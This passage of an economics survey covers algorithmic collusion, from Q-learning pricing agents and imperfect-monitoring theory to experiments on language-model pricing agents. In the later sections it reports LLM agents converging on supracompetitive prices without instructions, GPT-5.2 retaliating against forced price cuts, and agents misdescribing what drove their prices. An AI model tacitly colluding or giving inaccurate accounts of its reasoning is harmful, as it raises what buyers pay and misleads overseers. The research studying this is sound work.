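The researchers trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues. They sorted the policies by how well each does with its training partner and how well it does against an opponent that plays a best response to it. "Colluding" policies do well with their partner but badly against a best response. "Robust colluding" policies do well against both, because cooperating is the most profitable reply to them. "Less colluding" policies earn little even with their partner. The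 agents' owners could choose among ten combinations of policy type and learning rate, and the matching procedure did not pair former training partners.

When costs are equal, it is an equilibrium for both owners to choose a colluding policy with a high learning rate of 0.5, and the agents' profit gain is about 70% after 10,000 rounds. In another equilibrium, the owners randomise between colluding and robust colluding policies, and the profit gain is about 50%. By comparison, agents that had trained together reached more than 80% with little or no adaptation. Separately trained agents can therefore collude if they keep learning, although frozen agents usually fail to collude with new partners.

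The best learning rate depends on the policy. Colluding policies benefit from fast learning because it limits how long an opponent can exploit them. For robust colluding policies, Luo and colleagues find that slower learning tends to be better because it preserves a policy that already works. This is consistent with a slow-changing policy acting as a commitment, but the evidence is mixed. The fastest-learning robust policies had slightly higher profit gains than the slowest (39.7% versus 37.5%) against an opponent drawn at random from the ten options.

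Collusion broke down when the firms had unequal costs. With unit costs of 1 and 0.8, the lower-cost firm did best with a policy that colluded less and hardly adapted, and the other firm could not induce it to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues had found high profits even with a larger cost difference, but their agents trained together and used the same settings. Collusion was also weaker when the owners could choose agents with pessimistic starting values, which in effect made the agents expect less cooperation from their opponents.

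Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats between pretrained policies. A robust colluding policy may still deter undercutting, since a threat can work without being credible. The equilibria hold only among the ten available options, so an owner with a wider choice of algorithms might find a more profitable one.

### How long learning takes

An agent that learns to collude in a week and one that needs a century have the same long-run average reward. No-regret guarantees have a similar weakness, since they require only that average regret eventually vanish. In the example with ten prices, multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, has a total regret of at most about 10.7√T euros after T rounds. It takes about 46,000 rounds before this bound guarantees that the learner has charged 9 in at least 90% of them. The algorithm may be much faster in practice, but the bound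 does not guarantee it.

Luo and colleagues assume that prices change every 15 minutes, as they can on Amazon, so their 10,000 rounds correspond to about three months. They find less collusion between Q-learning agents after only one month. At that rate, Calvano and colleagues' agents originally took around 43 years (1.5 million rounds) to train, and re-matched agents needed nearly 14 months (roughly 40,000 rounds) to restore high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stress that firms would bear the cost of this relearning at live prices.

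Firms can do the initial training in a simulation, so the 43 years are not in themselves an obstacle. Adapting to a real rival is harder to speed up, because the rival can respond only as fast as prices change. If firms revise their programs five times a year, as in Lamba and Zhuk's illustration, an agent has about 7,000 rounds between one firm's successive revisions, less than a fifth of the time the re-matched agents needed.

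## Punishing a deviation that cannot be seen clearly

The theorems on credible threats assume that every player sees every move, but many sellers see much less. A firm may notice only that its sales have fallen, which could mean that a rival is offering secret discounts or that demand has fallen across the market. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. It is public if all firms see the same noisy signal, such as a market price, and private if each firm sees a different one, such as its own sales. Even a firm that sees all its rival's prices usually cannot see the program that sets them, so it doesn't know how the rival would respond to an undercut until it tries one.

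### Price wars that nobody caused

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) examines how a cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain. The firms in its model choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which falls if a rival produces too much or if demand is weak. The firms restrict output while the price stays above a trigger level. If it drops below that level, they produce the competitive quantity for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again.

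No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war follows a spell of weak demand. The firms know this but still respond to low prices with a price war, because otherwise each firm could produce more and blame the low price on weak demand.

The threat is credible because competitive output is a best response to competitive output, and because all firms see the same price and so agree on when a price war starts and ends. Subgame perfection rules out little here, because it only restricts play after histories that all players can identify, and there are few of those when actions are hidden. Economists instead use perfect public equilibrium, in which each player's strategy depends only on the public signals and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every sequence of signals.

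A small example shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed cheating. Two firms simultaneously set a high or low price in each round. Neither sees the other's price, but both see a market index with normally distributed noise. Each firm that prices low reduces the index's mean by one standard deviation. A firm's actual reward depends only on its own price and the index, and its average reward for each pair of prices is the same as in the alternating price game. If the index falls far enough below its usual level, both firms price low for T rounds and then return to the high price.

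Let p be the probability of an alarm when both firms price high, and q the probability when one undercuts. High prices last 1/p rounds on average before a war of T rounds, so firms that follow the plan average

$$\frac{3/p+T}{1/p+T}\;=\;1+\frac{2}{1+pT}.$$

A firm that undercuts whenever its rival prices high earns an average reward of 1 + 3/(1+qT). Undercutting therefore does not raise its average reward if T(2q − 3p) is at least 1.

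| Alarm when the index is below its usual level by | False alarms per round | Alarms per undercut | Shortest war that deters | Average reward | Discount factor needed if war never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 50% | 84% | 6 rounds | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 2 rounds | 2.52 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 5 rounds | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 25 rounds | 2.93 | 0.96 |

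The most sensitive alarm catches most undercuts but triggers so many price wars that the firms earn little more than in permanent competition. Firms that care only about average profit do better with a rare alarm and a long war. A very low index is much stronger evidence of cheating than a slightly low one, since an undercut makes an alarm at three standard deviations about 17 times as likely. The economist David Pearce argued more generally, in a 1992 survey quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), that punishing more signals more mildly usually wastes profit, because the wider set of signals distinguishes good from bad behaviour less well.

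Firms that discount the future cannot make up for undetected cheating by fighting longer price wars. At a discount factor of 0.95, even an endless price war does not deter undercutting if the trigger is set at three standard deviations. If the firms could see each other's prices, a discount factor of 1/3 would be enough to deter it.

### Shifting profit from one firm to another

A price war costs the innocent firm as much as the firm that cheated. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) avoids most of this loss by moving future profit between firms. If the signals suggest that firm A cheated, A's share of that profit falls and firm B's rises.

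Their theorem covers games with finitely many actions and public signals. If players are patient enough, perfect public equilibria can support any payoffs in the interior of the set where every player gets more than its adversarial value. As in the version for visible actions, this set must have as many dimensions as there are players. The signals must also meet two conditions. First, whatever fixed actions the others take, a player must not be able to reproduce the signal probabilities of one of its actions by mixing its other actions. Second, for every pair of players, there must be some way of playing in which the signals distinguish a deviation by one from a deviation by the other.

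The price example meets these conditions if the firms divide the index into at least three bands. When both firms price high, the index falls equally whichever one undercuts. But when A prices high and B prices low, a deviation by A can only lower the index and a deviation by B can only raise it. The theorem needs only one such combination of prices, so very patient firms can get as close to 3 each as they like. They may need to randomise, and their strategies are far more complicated than a price war.

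Sales figures can help firms identify which of them may have deviated. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study firms that hide their prices but can see each other's quantities, the setting George Stigler had in mind when he raised the problem of imperfect monitoring in 1964. If the number of customers is roughly fixed, a firm that undercuts its rival sells more and the rival sells less. The firms then know which of them to suspect, and they can compensate the one that sold too little instead of starting a price war.

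### Longer tests for players who count only the average

Players who care only about their long-run average reward can make errors in detecting deviations as rare as they like by collecting more evidence before they react. In the 1980s, Roy Radner used tests based on accumulated evidence to show that partners who see only their joint output can sustain efficient cooperation if they do not discount future rewards.

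In the price example, suppose the firms look at the average index over a block of 10,000 rounds. If both price high throughout, this average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so an alarm set 0.05 below the usual level sounds by mistake about once in 3.5 million blocks. A firm that undercuts in a tenth of the rounds lowers the average by 0.1 and escapes detection with the same probability. It could probably escape by undercutting in a few per cent of rounds, or it could undercut more after the index happens to start the block high, but it would gain very little per round.

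With longer blocks, the firms can move the alarm closer to the usual level and still make fewer mistakes. If they keep lengthening the blocks, the share of time lost to mistaken wars and the gain from undetected cheating both tend to zero. They can therefore average 3 each without knowing who cheated. But longer blocks also delay punishment. At one round per hour, the first block of 10,000 rounds lasts more than a year, and a firm could undercut its rival for that whole time before the rival reacted.

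Statistical tests cannot detect a deviation that leaves no trace. Ehud Lehrer studied such deviations around 1990 in two-player games with average payoffs. Roughly, long tests can deter any deviation that changes what the other player sees, but in an equilibrium no player can be able to gain from a deviation that doesn't. If a firm could profit from a discount that never affected its rival's signals, it would offer the discount in every round.

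### When each firm sees a different signal

Private signals make punishment hard to coordinate. Suppose each firm plans to price high until it sees a bad signal of its own, then start a price war. Firm A sees a bad signal. If A is certain that B follows the plan, A must conclude that the signal was bad luck and that B probably saw nothing wrong. B will then price high in the next round and is likely to notice if A prices low. The threat that deters A from undercutting therefore also deters it from starting the price war. But if A ignores bad signals, B can undercut without being punished.

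One solution is for B to randomise. If B sometimes prices low, a bad signal is evidence about what B did. Another is to make each firm indifferent between its actions whatever the other has seen, so that it doesn't need to guess what the other saw. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) proves that patient players can sustain almost the same payoffs as they could if actions were visible, provided the signals are rich enough. Such strategies depend on finely balanced probabilities, so the theorem doesn't show that pricing programs are likely to learn them.

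Firms can also report their signals to each other, though their collusion is then no longer tacit. If the firms have reasons to report truthfully, these reports make private information public, which makes it much easier to agree on when to punish.

### What a computer can still decide

The exact test for credible threats begins by computing adversarial values, and hidden information can make this step impossible. In 2010, Degorre, Doyen and colleagues showed in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Games with Imperfect Information* that if a player doesn't see where the token is, no program can decide for every such game whether that player can secure an average above 0. This holds even if the player sees nothing at all, and a similar problem is also undecidable if the player has only finite memory.

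Degorre and colleagues' proof uses counter machines, which are simple computers with two counters that a program can raise, lower or test for zero. These machines can carry out any computation, and no general method can determine whether a given machine ever stops. The proof turns such a machine into a game. The version below is adapted slightly to use the lower limit of the average.

1. The player, who sees nothing, must write out a complete run of the machine, from start to stop, again and again. Each run earns a reward of 1.
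2. The opponent secretly chooses something to check. In each run, for example, it can follow one of the counters. If the player treats that counter as zero when it isn't, or lowers it below zero, the opponent takes the reward back.
3. The player never learns what the opponent is checking, so it must avoid every mistake.

If the machine stops, the player can repeat the correct run forever and average more than 0. If the machine never stops, every finished run contains a mistake, and the opponent can hold the average to 0 or less. A program that could decide whether the player can secure an average above 0 would therefore also decide whether the machine stops.

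Hunter, Pérez and Raskin (2014) point out that games with asymmetric information may not be determined. In a small example from Degorre and colleagues, the opponent sets a hidden switch at the start, and its setting decides which of two actions gives the player −1 per step instead of 0. Without randomising, the player can guarantee at most −1/2, by using both actions equally often. Yet neither setting keeps the player below 0, because a player who chose the right action would receive 0. The adversarial value therefore depends on which side must commit first.

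The problem becomes decidable again if the player can work out the reward of each step from what it sees. A program can then track the set of vertices where the token might be. All these possibilities imply the same rewards, so the program can solve an ordinary game whose positions are these sets. Degorre and colleagues show that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. It therefore has no polynomial-time solution, which has not been proved for NP-complete problems.

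Bouyer (2017), in *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring*, studies how to decide whether some Nash equilibrium gives every player a payoff within given bounds. The players move simultaneously, remember their own actions and see a signal after each round. Bouyer excludes randomised strategies, which often make such questions undecidable even with full information.

The method keeps a list of suspects and records, for each one, where the token could be if that player had deviated, given the signals so far. In one example with three players, player 2 learns from a green signal that player 1 or player 3 has deviated, but not which, so it must choose an action that works against both. Players 1 and 3 each know whether they deviated, so the innocent one can help with the right punishment. An equilibrium exists if the players can always hold every remaining suspect to its agreed payoff.

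This method gives an algorithm if the public signal reveals every player's rewards. If each player can work out only its own reward, from the signal and its own actions, no general algorithm exists, even for two players.

| What players see | Question about mean payoffs, unless stated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every move, one player at a time | Is there an SPE within given bounds? | Decidable, NP-complete |
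| Neither the token nor the rewards, for one player | Can that player secure more than a given average? | Undecidable |
| Not the token, but enough to infer each reward | Can that player secure a given average? | Decidable, EXPTIME-complete |
| A public signal that reveals everyone's rewards | Is there a Nash equilibrium within given bounds? | Decidable, at least as hard as any problem in EXPTIME |
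| A public signal from which each player can infer only its own rewards | Is there a Nash equilibrium within given bounds? | Undecidable, even for two players |
| Different signals for different players | Is there any Nash equilibrium, if each player simply wins or loses? | Undecidable, even for three players |

So public monitoring alone is not enough. In Green and Porter's market, the price is public, but a firm also needs to know its own output to work out its profit. Bouyer's games have no random demand, so the theorem does not apply directly to that market. Undecidability also means only that no program can find equilibria for every market with this kind of information. Economists can still find them in a particular market, as Green and Porter did.

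The decidable case also takes a lot of computation. With three firms and 20 vertices, the lists of suspects can take more than 10¹⁸ forms. Bouyer's results also concern Nash equilibria, so the punishments need not be credible.

### Q-learning agents that see only the market price

In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning agents in a market based on Green and Porter's. Two agents each choose one of 15 output levels, and demand is randomly high or low in each period. The agents see only the previous market price. At average demand, each agent produces 100 in competition and 75 under perfect collusion. At about a third of the possible prices, an agent cannot work out its rival's output even if it knows its own.

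The agents reached an average profit gain of 76%. Calzolari and colleagues compared four versions of the market to separate the effect of hidden outputs from that of random demand.

| Profit gain | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see both outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Agents see only the price | 89.6% | 76.3% |

Random demand lowers the profit gain by 4.4 points when agents see both outputs and by 13.4 points when they see only the price. The difference, about 9 points, is the estimated loss from imperfect monitoring. With constant demand, agents that see only the price do better than those that see both outputs, possibly because their tables are smaller and they explore each cell more often.

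In a version with five demand levels and larger shocks, the agents still reached 72%, and the same calculation gives a loss of almost 18 points. This comparison is rough because the agents in this version could choose from 27 output levels, while the constant-demand figures come from the original market.

These agents remember only one period, so they cannot count the rounds of a price war. The average learned rule raises output gradually as the last price falls. The response to a low price is mild enough for the next price to be a little higher, which brings a milder response, and so on until the war ends. If the agents simply produced more whenever the price was below a trigger, the extra output would keep the price low and the war would never end. Wars follow both extra output by a rival and weak demand, as in Green and Porter's equilibrium.

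The evidence that these wars deter cheating is weaker than the resemblance suggests. The smooth rule is an average over 1,000 sessions, and Calzolari and colleagues report that individual rules vary considerably. They forced one agent to produce more for a period and showed that the other responded, but they don't report how often the extra output lost money. They also don't calculate the best-response gain, which was large for almost all the Q-learning pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested with visible prices.

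Agents with noisy information coped better with new partners. After re-matching, their profit gain fell from about 75% to 40%, then rose above 60% within a few thousand periods. With visible prices, the same team had found that it fell from 85% to about 20%. A rule that responds only to the market price may work with more partners than one that responds to every combination of two prices.

These results suggest that partly hiding rivals' prices from pricing programs, as a regulator might do to prevent collusion, would reduce profits only modestly. Hiding them completely makes punishment impossible but does not guarantee competition, since Eschenbaum and colleagues found high prices among agents that saw only their own prices.

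### Threats that stay hidden until someone triggers them

An agent can also be unable to tell whether a rival would punish an undercut, even when it sees every price. Suppose the rival has priced high for a year. It may be following a trigger strategy that would start a permanent price war after one undercut, or it may price high whatever happens. Its past prices are identical in both cases.

This isn't a problem in equilibrium theory, because a Nash equilibrium requires only that each player's strategy be a best response to the strategies the others actually follow, regardless of how the player came to know them. A firm in equilibrium therefore responds correctly to the threat without ever having seen it carried out.

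A learner that starts without this knowledge must undercut to find out what happens, and some threats make that very harmful to its reward. In the alternating price game, a single undercut against a permanent price war lowers the learner's average reward from 3 to at most 1 for ever, so it can test that threat only once. Against the rule that answers with one low-price turn, an undercut lowers its total reward by only 2. Because this punishment is mild and temporary, the learner can test it repeatedly.

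Noise makes a threat even harder to discover. In the earlier example with an alarm at two standard deviations and wars of five rounds, only 16% of undercuts set off an alarm, so a firm that undercuts ten times has an 18% chance of seeing no war at all. Each undercut gains the firm 1, but the extra risk of war turns that into an average net loss of about 0.22. Outcomes vary so much that the firm would need around 900 undercuts before its estimate of this loss was two standard errors from zero, even if the timing of wars were the only source of noise.

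Lopes de Moraes and De Losso started play at the high price when they tested frozen Q-learning agents against scripted opponents. If play had started from random prices, an opponent with a trigger strategy would usually have treated the first price as an undercut and charged the competitive price from then on. The agents would have faced the same prices as against an opponent that always competes, so the test could not have shown whether they respond to threats.

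The agents' average collusion index was 0.67 with their training partners. With nine scripted opponents, it ranged only from 0.12, against a firm that always charged the competitive price, to 0.22, against one that always charged the monopoly price. The agents were no longer learning, so they could not learn to avoid punishment even when an opponent visibly carried out its threat.

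## Threats between language-model agents

Unlike Q-learning agents, pricing agents built on language models start with knowledge of cartels and price wars from their training texts. They also write out reasons for their prices, and an owner can change their behaviour by editing a sentence in the prompt. Pairs of them often settle on high prices within a few hundred periods, while Q-learning agents need hundreds of thousands. Threats could sustain these high prices, but so could habits or mistaken beliefs.

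### High prices without instructions to collude

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two language-model agents in the market model of Calvano and colleagues. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92, but the agents don't know the demand function. In each of 300 periods, each agent receives its unit cost and a record of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits over up to 100 past periods. It also receives two short files of plans and insights that it wrote the period before. It then explains its reasoning, rewrites both files and sets a price. The agents cannot communicate.

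Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 in their main runs, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had a market to itself. They compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. The profitability prompt added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, while the undercutting prompt added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The undercutting prompt produced an average price of 1.69, a collusion index of about 0.5. The profitability prompt produced higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level. With GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, the profitability prompt produced an average price of 1.79, an index of about 0.7.

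### Evidence that agents avoid price wars

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched 88,419 sentences from the GPT-4 agents' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and a text classifier labelled 221 of these as being about avoiding one. They went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with one of these sentences, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. In the same test, sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038, so erasing the insights cannot explain both effects.

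Concern about price wars therefore raises an agent's price, but the experiment doesn't show how the rival would respond to a cut. Two agents could both keep prices high to avoid a price war that neither would wage, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

To measure how the agents actually respond to each other, Fish and colleagues relate each agent's price to both agents' prices in the previous period. Under the profitability prompt, a rival price 10 cents lower goes with a price about 1 cent lower in the next period. Under the undercutting prompt, the figure is 0.2 cents. They interpret this as consistent with rewards and punishments. However, a firm that cares only about current profit also lowers its price when its rival does, because its most profitable price falls. In this market, it would respond to a 10-cent cut by lowering its own price by about 4 cents.

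Fish and colleagues never force an agent to undercut, so they don't measure how much an agent would gain from a single price cut, let alone from the best deviation. The best deviation would be harder to compute than for the frozen tables of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, because a language-model agent's responses depend on a long price history and its own notes, and are partly random.

In another experiment, Fish and colleagues gave one agent the undercutting prompt and its partner the other prompt. The first agent charged less and earned more than its partner. It might have earned even more by pricing as high as its partner, so the result doesn't prove that undercutting increases profit.

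### Forcing an agent to undercut

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether agents retaliate against price cuts. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared the rival's next prices with those in the original. They looked for a larger response than a firm maximising only current profit would make. Of nine untrained models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 responded that strongly without instructions to punish.

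The table shows results for agents with the profitability prompt. A response of 1 means that the rival matches the cut in full.

| Agent | Average collusion index | Response to a 10% cut | Response of a firm maximising current profit | Replies that mention price wars or retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2, told that only current profit counts | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2% |
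| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 5% |

Tran and Yu also repeated Fish and colleagues' regression with gpt-oss-20b agents told that only current profit counts. These agents have no reason to punish, yet the coefficient on the rival's last price was 0.21, twice GPT-4's under the same prompt. The regression therefore can't distinguish punishment from ordinary competition.

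GPT-5.2's retaliation did not reliably produce a cartel. Prices settled at cartel-like levels in only two of eight sessions. In another, both firms stayed well above the monopoly price and earned 39% less than they would have under competition. Average profit was 14% above the competitive level, but with so few sessions, this could be chance.

In one of the cartel-like sessions, both firms charged about 1.81, and the rival matched every forced cut in full. Under the demand formula, each firm earns about 0.328 per period at that price. A firm that cuts to 1.63 earns 0.368 in that period, but only 0.229 in the next, when it has returned to 1.81 and its rival charges 1.63. If the rival always copies the firm's last price, a permanent cut to 1.63 yields an average of 0.283, and a cut in every second period yields 0.298. Both averages are below 0.328, so matching would deter both patterns for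 a firm that maximises its long-run average, provided the rival never stops matching. Tran and Yu tested only one-period cuts.

Strict copying by both firms would not be a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE). After one cut, the firms would take turns charging the lower price forever and earn an average of 0.298 each, so either would gain by returning to 1.81 and staying there. GPT-5.2 avoided this alternation in five of six tests in this session. The firm that had undercut did not copy its rival's reply, and both prices went straight back to 1.81.

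Tran and Yu then restored the session, with its price history and written plans, but changed the objective so that only current profit counted. The response fell to 0.40, about what would be expected of a firm maximising current profit. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to match cuts for the sake of future profit, as an agent with a credible threat would. The evidence is thin, since it comes from four forced cuts in one session. The cuts lost about as much under both objectives, so the size of the response is better evidence of punishment than the loss.

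Many other models seem to set high prices simply because they favour certain numbers, whatever the currency unit. Tran and Yu tested seven open-weight agents with a prompt of their own, then multiplied every amount of money by ten. This leaves the collusion index of every equilibrium unchanged, but it changed the index of six of the agents. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the index fell from 0.85 to −0.09. In a simulated financial market, none of the untrained agents punished unless told to.

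### What training teaches about punishment

Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against scripted rivals. Against a rival that copied the model's last price, the model learned to keep its price high but never learned to respond to a cut. It did learn to match cuts when trained against another rival, which undercut the monopoly price in about half of all periods.

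In the main runs, two copies of the same agent charged about twice their cost and earned about 50% more than in competition, whether the agent had been trained with the copying rival or the undercutting rival. A forced 10% price cut gained 0.39 of a period's competitive profit against the agent trained with the copying rival, but lost 0.18 against the agent trained with the undercutting rival. Even training with the undercutting rival produced pairs that punished price cuts effectively in only four of nine runs.

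A price war below the competitive level would have stopped the rival from undercutting for ten periods, and the agent would have gained more than it lost. A learner has to try a costly punishment often enough to discover that it is worthwhile, but in each run the agent tried this one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies to an undercut, and no agent learned it unaided. When Tran and Yu forced a war in one reply out of ten, the agent learned to wage it in all four runs, but in three of them it did so only in situations like those in training.

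### Agents with different patience or data

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ask whether collusion survives when the agents differ. In their model, two firms charge an agreed price until they detect an undercut, then compete forever. Let C be a firm's profit per period from collusion, N its competitive profit and D its profit in a period when it undercuts. If the rival detects an undercut with probability ρ, the firm keeps to the agreed price when its discount factor satisfies

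$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{D-C}{D-C+\rho\,(C-N)} .$$

With the rewards of the alternating price game (D = 4, C = 3 and N = 1), the threshold is 1/3 if detection is certain (ρ = 1), 1/2 if ρ = 1/2 and 5/6 if ρ = 1/10. Both firms must meet their thresholds, so one firm that is impatient or rarely notices an undercut is enough to prevent collusion.

If both firms care only about their long-run average payoff, they meet these thresholds whenever there is any chance of detection. They therefore cannot differ in patience, as the firms that Keppo and colleagues study do, and differences in their data matter only if a firm notices nothing at all.

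The experiments mostly use a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the same market. The prompt states each agent's discount factor, which is 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. Each setting has ten runs. A run ends when prices stay within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

| Agents | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
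| Both impatient | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |
| Patient agent and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |

Unequal patience and unequal data both lower prices, as the model predicts. But the model also predicts that collusion will fail completely, and prices stay 10% above the competitive level with unequal patience and 7% above it with unequal data. Threats aren't needed to explain the 10%. If an impatient firm best-responds to its rival's price, it partly matches any increase, so a patient firm can gain by charging more. In this market the patient firm does best at about 1.64, to which the best response is about 1.54. The average of these prices is 8% above the competitive price.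 In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60.

In a reported run where only one agent saw its rival's prices, the uninformed agent held its price near 1.60. The informed agent settled at about 1.55, and its rival did not retaliate. This fits the idea that a firm can't punish undercutting that it doesn't notice, although the uninformed agent could have learned something from its own sales.

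Fish and colleagues found no such effect of patience when they told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction. This is consistent with the theory, because any discount factor below 1 fits the instruction, and in this market the threat of permanent competition can support even the monopoly price at a discount factor of about 0.4.

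The runs with Q-learners never met the convergence rule, so the table gives the lowest price in the final period. Prices against the Q-learner that kept learning were about as high as in the runs with unequal data. The agents failed to settle on a common price, but buyers still paid more than they would have under competition. Keppo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a Q-learning rival breaks up collusion.

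Agents that differed in model size took 458 rounds to agree, compared with 195 for agents of the same size, but the price was almost the same. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually moved towards it.

Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments don't identify why agents collude, and they never force an agent to deviate. A check with GPT-5-mini suggests that the prompt may do more than change how much a threat of punishment matters to the agents. Two patient agents charged 2.31, a price far above the monopoly level that earns each only about 7% more than competition would. Two impatient agents charged 1.05, barely above their cost of 1, although the equilibrium price for firms that count only current profit is 1.47. Telling patient agents to avoid collusion also lowered prices to about 1.04. These agents may simply have taken the wording as a cue to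 price high or low.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents. They compared every price with the competitive price for two firms, even though the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The next table adds the increase over the competitive price for the actual number of sellers, calculated from their demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase as reported | Competitive price for that number | Increase over that price | Collusion index |
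|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 0.26 |

Three agents reached exactly the monopoly price. With four, the index was much lower and the agents took 542 rounds to agree. Five agents never met the convergence rule, so their figure is again the lowest price in the final period. Collusion was weaker with four or five sellers, but even five kept prices well above the competitive level.

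### Written plans as threats

Some of GPT-5.2's plans state a threat, such as a rule to match any price cut in the next round, and the model acted on such rules in the forced-cut tests. Other models' texts are a poor guide to their behaviour. Open-weight agents mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their replies, but none retaliated in the tests. Six of 40 final plans by gpt-oss-20b contained a rule to match a lower price, but its agents did not match the forced cuts. Most of these rules covered prices near the competitive level, where matching is close to a best response anyway.

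In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models by comparing the reasons that agents gave with statistical links in their prices. The most collusive model stated its cooperative intentions accurately but misdescribed which factors affected its prices. With three sellers, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of which rivals influenced it, but still priced above the competitive level. However, if no rival undercut an agent, even an accurate account of its past prices doesn't show how it would respond to undercutting.

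The agents of Fish and colleagues keep their written plans private and may rewrite them every period, so the plans also don't commit them as programs do in Salcedo's model. When Tran and Yu changed GPT-5.2's objective, the model stopped matching cuts in full even though its plans still contained the rule.

The prompt also limits what an agent can remember. The prompts in Fish et al. and Keppo et al. include at most 100 past periods. A permanent price war is still possible, because its low prices remain visible and can keep it going. But after 100 periods the agent can no longer see who started it, and a rival that undercuts once every 101 periods always appears to be doing so for the first time.

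An agent can get around the limit by keeping a record in its notes. One of GPT-5.2's plans set a five-round countdown after a price cut. A running total could in principle support the ever-longer punishments that some equilibria require, but the agent would have to copy it correctly every period. If it had a 99.9% chance of doing so each time, the record would stay correct through a 1,000-period punishment only 37% of the time.

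## Checking particular agents for credible threats

The threshold problem is to decide whether a market has any collusive equilibrium. An authority investigating two particular pricing agents instead needs to decide whether those agents' strategies form one. This is much easier once the strategies are known, because nobody has to search for them. The difficulty is getting access to the strategies. The authority may have the agents' complete programs, may only be able to test them, or may have only a record of prices.

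### With the complete strategies

A Mealy machine describes a strategy with a fixed amount of memory. It has finitely many internal states, including a starting state. Each time the token reaches a vertex, the machine reads the vertex and moves to a new state, and if the vertex belongs to its player, it also picks the next edge. Any deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory works this way. The ever-longer punishments of the token game require a counter that can grow without limit, so Mealy machines cannot represent them.

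*Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) proves that a computer can check in polynomial time whether strategies of this kind form a Nash equilibrium or a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) of a mean-payoff game. An SPE has to hold after infinitely many histories, but each history leaves the machine in one of finitely many states, and past rewards don't affect a mean payoff. Histories that end at the same vertex with the same internal state are therefore equivalent, so the check only has to cover these combinations of vertex and state, called positions below.

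The proof uses a graph that tracks two plays at once, one in which every player follows the machine and one in which a single player deviates. The strategies fail the test exactly when this graph contains a loop, reachable from the start, on which the deviating player's average reward is higher in the second play than in the first. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding loops with a negative total, can find such a loop quickly. For the SPE test, the two plays can also begin after any history.

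The calculation is simple for a single player because, once the rivals' strategies are fixed, only the deviating player has choices left in the graph of positions. Any long path through a finite graph consists of loops and a leftover stretch of limited length, so no deviation can have a higher long-run average reward than the best loop the player can reach, which Karp's algorithm finds.

Suppose firm B in the alternating price game responds to an undercut by pricing low for one turn. It prices low if A's price is low and its own standing price is high, and otherwise it prices high. B's machine needs two states to record this standing price. On its turn, firm A faces one of two positions.

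| Position on A's turn | A sets | A's next two rewards | Position on A's next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's price high | high | 3, 3 | B's price high |
| B's price high | low | 4, 1 | B's price low |
| B's price low | high | 0, 3 | B's price high |
| B's price low | low | 1, 4 | B's price high |

The graph has three loops. A averages 3 per step by always pricing high, 2.5 by undercutting and then pricing low again (10 over four steps), and 2 by undercutting and then returning to the high price (8 over four steps). No strategy earns A an average above 3 against this rival.

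There are eight positions, since each firm's price can be high or low and either firm can be about to move. If both firms use the rule, prices return to high from all eight, so each firm averages 3 after every history. This is the best either firm can do, so the strategies are an SPE.

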